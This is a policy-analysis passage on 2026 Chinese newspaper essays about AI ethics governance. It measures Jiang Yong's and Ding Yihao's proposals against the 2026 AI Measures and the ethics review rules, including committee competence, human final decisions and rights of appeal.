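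Liu's point would still matter if China had far fewer committees. A hospital committee with long experience of drug trials may check the tumour software's consent form line by line and never ask about older scanners. A committee should pass a case it cannot handle to another committee, but one that knows little about machine learning may not realise what it has missed. The Review Measures require members to have suitable ability and attend regular training. They also promise state support for certifying committees but do not make certification compulsory.

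The service centres and training in the 2026 AI Measures are a reasonable way to address uneven competence among reviewers, since staff who review fifty diagnostic tools a year should learn what goes wrong with them. They are a weaker remedy for reviews that are only a formality, because a skilled reviewer may still have reason to be lenient if the centre depends on fees from the companies it reviews and those companies can choose among centres.

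Guangming Daily's articles only partly address these problems. Neither Yang's report nor Zheng's essay mentions the institutional committees that would have to apply the rules. Zheng takes a position close to Zhao's in asking for strict treatment of high-risk uses and more freedom elsewhere, but he discusses how much safety to demand and does not consider whether reviewers can judge it.

Jiang Yong comes closest to admitting the danger that ethics review becomes a formality. In his September essay, he calls for strict ethics review of algorithms in tutoring and public services, and warns that principles have little effect on technology until someone turns them into rules that people can apply and check. Zhao, by contrast, complains that the rules exist but institutions follow them only as a formality. In October, Ding Yihao called for review at every stage, which would give committees still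 more to do and makes it more important to know whether they can do it well.

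## Two essays of 2026 on turning AI ethics into rules

Jiang Yong and Ding Yihao wrote about AI ethics for Guangming Daily in the autumn of 2026, about half a year after the 2026 AI Measures took effect. Their essays set nearly the same standard. Jiang wants rules that people can carry out, check and enforce, and Ding wants norms that firms can put into practice and inspectors can verify, with someone answerable for breaches.

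### Jiang Yong's argument from Marx

Jiang, a lecturer at Nanjing Normal University, begins with the difference between people and machines. Marx wrote that people apply an "inherent measure" to the things they make. Jiang takes this measure to be value judgement and moral choice, and holds that AI has neither. In his view, a machine can simulate human thinking but has no purposes of its own. He also quotes Marx's description of locomotives, railways and telegraphs as organs of the human brain, created by the human hand. Jiang sees AI as another such tool, which has meaning only through the human needs it serves.

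His firmest rule, which he draws from this, is that when algorithms are used in trials, medical diagnosis or the allocation of resources, people must make the final decision and the algorithm may only advise. He adds that a tool reflects the values of those who design and use it, so institutions should define the rights and duties of developers, deployers and users, and combine risk assessment, monitoring and accountability in one process. He wants responsibility divided into layers so that rigid management does not stifle innovation, but he does not say which bodies would form the layers.

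AI's lack of purposes is a weak reason to bar it from making final decisions, since lifts also lack purposes and we let them run without a person approving each stop. Zhang Baoming, writing in the same newspaper in October, gives a better reason. He argues that a doctor must sign an AI diagnosis, however accurate it may be, because the doctor can stake a professional reputation on it and answer for a mistake. AI feels no remorse, and nobody can effectively hold it to account. This reason fits courts and hospitals well, because people harmed by a wrong decision there need someone who can explain and correct it.

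### Whether AI is more than a tool

Jiang's view of AI is close to the official one. In his speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July, Xi Jinping said AI should become humanity's "trusted tool", according to the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. Jiang uses the same phrase without quotation marks.

Other scholars in Guangming Daily go further. In July Chen Hao argued that AI was already a generative force in producing knowledge. Chen's example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. By playing against itself, it found effective moves that human players had undervalued, and professionals then changed their idea of a good move. The editors printed Chen's essay beside an opposing one and invited readers to join the debate. In August Zhai Yun wrote that AI had grown from a question-and-answer assistant into a "digital labour force" and was becoming a partner.

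On 13 November, Zhang Min of Jilin University took a position close to Jiang's, quoting the same words of Marx about organs of the brain. Zhang argues that organisations set an AI system's goals and that its training data come from human history. The system also cannot be a "knowing subject", because in Marxist theory only people who act in the world and live in social relations can be one. But Zhang allows AI some "relatively independent" room, since people's instructions do not cover everything a system does. A recommendation system, for instance, adjusts to its users' reactions and also shapes what they like.

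Zhang's example is a problem for Jiang's rule. Someone who picks a video from a feed makes the final decision, but the software has already influenced their taste. Zhang therefore asks for supervision of platforms and limits on capital as well as human control. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, are another problem. Zhai warns that once an agent has access to accounts, software and devices, a mistaken instruction can lead to a series of actions. Jiang's rule works for a single decision such as a verdict, but for an agent that takes a hundred steps, he would have to say which steps need a person's approval.

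### Ding Yihao's programme

Ding, a professor at Northeastern University in China, treats AI as a strategic technology with unevenly distributed benefits and known risks. He spends the essay on what to do about them and hardly discusses what AI is.

He starts with access. Computing power, data, large models and skilled people are gathering in a few rich countries and leading companies, which makes it harder for small firms, research institutes and developing countries to enter the field. Ding proposes public computing, data and model services for them, at a cost they can control. He also wants training in digital skills, and products that older and disabled people can use. Ding applies fairness to who gets to build and use AI systems, while most writing on AI ethics applies it to whether a system treats people equally.

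He then calls for review at every stage, from design and data processing to training, release and updates. AI used in health care, finance, education and government services would face strict conditions for entering the market, constant monitoring and regular ethical re-examination. In lower-risk sectors, authorities would use model evaluations and safety tests to adjust the rules.

Ding specifies who must do what, which Jiang mostly leaves open. The government sets the red lines and coordinates supervision across departments. Companies are directly responsible, so they must build ethics review into their management, keep technical records and disclose what their systems cannot do. Members of the public should help to discuss rules and assess risks, rather than only complain afterwards. The government and companies must respond to public criticism in a way that the public can verify.

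In the last part, Ding observes that global AI ethics depends heavily on declarations and initiatives, which lack common means of enforcement. He proposes making the United Nations the main channel for talks. Countries would recognize each other's risk categories and testing procedures, and work together on evidence when harm crosses a border. He does not say which UN body would be responsible, or what would happen if a powerful state refused to take part.

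### Which official texts the essays cite

Jiang quotes only Marx and Xi in his essay. He does not name the Opinions, the Review Measures, the 2026 AI Measures or any other party or state document.

Ding quotes Xi on computing infrastructure and data. He also cites the third plenum, a full meeting of the party's Central Committee, on improving the management of generative AI and setting up a system to supervise AI safety. On 18 July 2024 that meeting adopted the CPC Central Committee's *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024). Ding's opening paragraph quotes, without giving a source, a question about how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics. It is one of four questions that Xi asked in his July speech. Like Jiang, Ding names neither the Opinions nor the two sets of measures. Both write of "AI ethics governance" instead of using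 the policy's own term, *keji lunli*.

Ding's omission of the Opinions is poor evidence that they no longer matter. He also leaves out the international action plan on AI ethics governance that the industry ministry published at the July conference, although it covers almost exactly his subject. Essays in the "study, reflect, practise, understand" column rely on the latest and highest political authority. By autumn 2026 that was Xi's speech, and a resolution of the whole Central Committee also carries more political weight than an opinion from two general offices.

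Lack of space only partly explains the omission of the Opinions. In a Guangming Daily essay of 19 July on China's part in global AI governance, Wang Junsheng had room to mention the 2023 rules on generative AI, two Chinese proposals on global governance and a white paper of June 2026. In that white paper, the government supports the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance, so Ding's proposal on this point restates existing policy. Wang Junsheng does not mention the Opinions either, though they are less relevant to his subject because they concern domestic ethics governance.

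The Opinions' continuing role is easier to see in the rules. Article 1 of the 2026 AI Measures lists them as one of its bases, along with the Science and Technology Progress Law and the Review Measures. Article 3 repeats the Opinions' five principles and adds two for AI: protecting privacy and security, and ensuring that systems are controllable and trustworthy. Ethics committees therefore still work with the 2022 principles, whether or not newspaper essays mention them. Ding's call for review at every stage agrees with "ethics first", but this doesn't show that he had the Opinions in mind, because he could have taken the idea from several later texts.

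### The essays by Jiang's own standard

If a principle binds only once people can carry it out, check it and enforce it, the same test applies to the two men's proposals. The 2026 AI Measures are a useful comparison because officials had to turn similar aims into rules.

| Proposal | Nearest provision in the 2026 AI Measures |
|---|---|
| People keep the final decision (Jiang) | Reviewers ask whether users can control, guide and intervene in a system's basic operation |
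| Companies keep technical records (Ding) | Reviewers ask whether logs cover data, algorithms and models at each stage |
| Companies disclose limits and hazards (Ding) | Reviewers ask whether developers reasonably disclose a system's purpose, logic and risks |
| Regular re-examination of high-risk uses (Ding) | Follow-up usually at least every 12 months, or every 6 for listed projects |
| Verifiable responses to public criticism (Ding) | Institutions must keep a channel open for reports of violations and deal with them |
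| Public computing power for small firms (Ding) | None, though small firms get support with ethics review |

Ding does better than Jiang on this test. An inspector can ask a company for its logs and see whether they exist, although Ding doesn't say how long the company must keep them or who may read them. Jiang's rule about the final decision sounds stricter but is harder to check, because a judge can defer to a program as easily as a tired radiologist can. To find out whether the judge is making the decision, a court could require written reasons before the judge sees the program's recommendation, then count how often the judge's conclusion differs from it. Jiang suggests no such check, and the official provision doesn't fill the gap, since a person can have the power to interrupt a system without making the decision.

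Ding also defines high-risk AI by sector, whereas the state's special list for second examinations is based on what a system does. A bank's automated lending system would face strict treatment under Ding's plan because it belongs to finance. It probably would not need the second examination, because the list's item on highly autonomous systems is limited to risks to safety or health. Under Article 26, even a listed project can skip the second examination if it already goes through registration or licensing that covers ethics, whereas Ding wants both controls on market entry and regular re-examination.

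Both men see a need for redress that the Measures barely meet. Jiang says that opaque and biased algorithms threaten people's right to a remedy, and Ding asks for channels through which people can object and appeal. Article 16 gives the right of appeal to the applicant, who has three working days to contest a committee's decision. A person later refused a loan by an approved system has no such right under the Measures and can only report a violation. Other laws may help, but the Measures leave a gap that neither Jiang nor Ding points out.

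The Measures only partly pass Jiang's test. Anyone can check a 30-day deadline, but reviewers must also judge whether the criteria for choosing training data are "reasonable", and the Measures give them no threshold. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* is therefore generous in describing the six headings for reviewers as an "operationalized indicator system".

### Wang Shuo's criticism and a reply

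Wang Shuo, the Tsinghua doctoral student who wants more empirical work in the field, published his criticism of academic research in February 2026, before either essay appeared, but much of it applies to both essays. He notes that institutions around the world issued more than 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines between 2016 and 2022, and that they repeat the same principles while practical measures remain scarce. He warns that the field may lose its credibility with policymakers if research stays at the level of principle.

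His remedies would help with both men's proposals. In an experiment, researchers could give judges or doctors faulty advice from a program and count how often they overrule it, which would show how much protection Jiang's rule provides. A survey of small firms could show whether the price of computing power keeps them out of AI, as Ding assumes, or whether they mainly lack data and staff.

Wang's example of a successful case study is research on food-delivery riders, in which sociologists showed how algorithms control their work. The 2026 AI Measures now direct reviewers to ask whether developers have taken steps against "algorithmic exploitation", a phrase that Geopolitechs connects with delivery and ride-hailing workers. Wang does not claim that the research led to the rule. But the research described a specific harm to one group of workers, while neither Jiang nor Ding mentions workers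 managed by algorithms.

Empirical work also has limits. Wang reports that an analysis of social media after the gene-edited babies scandal found some people who thought it more important for China to be first than to follow international ethical norms. A ministry would still need normative argument to decide whether those people are right, and Wang accepts that normative research has value.

The best defence of Jiang and Ding is that a newspaper essay of two or three thousand characters can tell scholars and officials which way policy should go, and regulators can then work out the procedure. It would be unreasonable to expect Jiang to set an error rate for diagnostic software. Article 34 of the Measures allows local and industry authorities to write more detailed rules, and the industry ministry's pilot programme, which Xinhua reported in May, is meant to find workable methods of review.

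This defence justifies leaving out thresholds and deadlines, but not leaving out the rules that already existed. Jiang calls for strict review without telling readers that China already had a procedure for it, or where that procedure falls short. Even in a short essay, Jiang could have included one sentence about the loan applicant who has no right of appeal, and a regulator could have acted on it.
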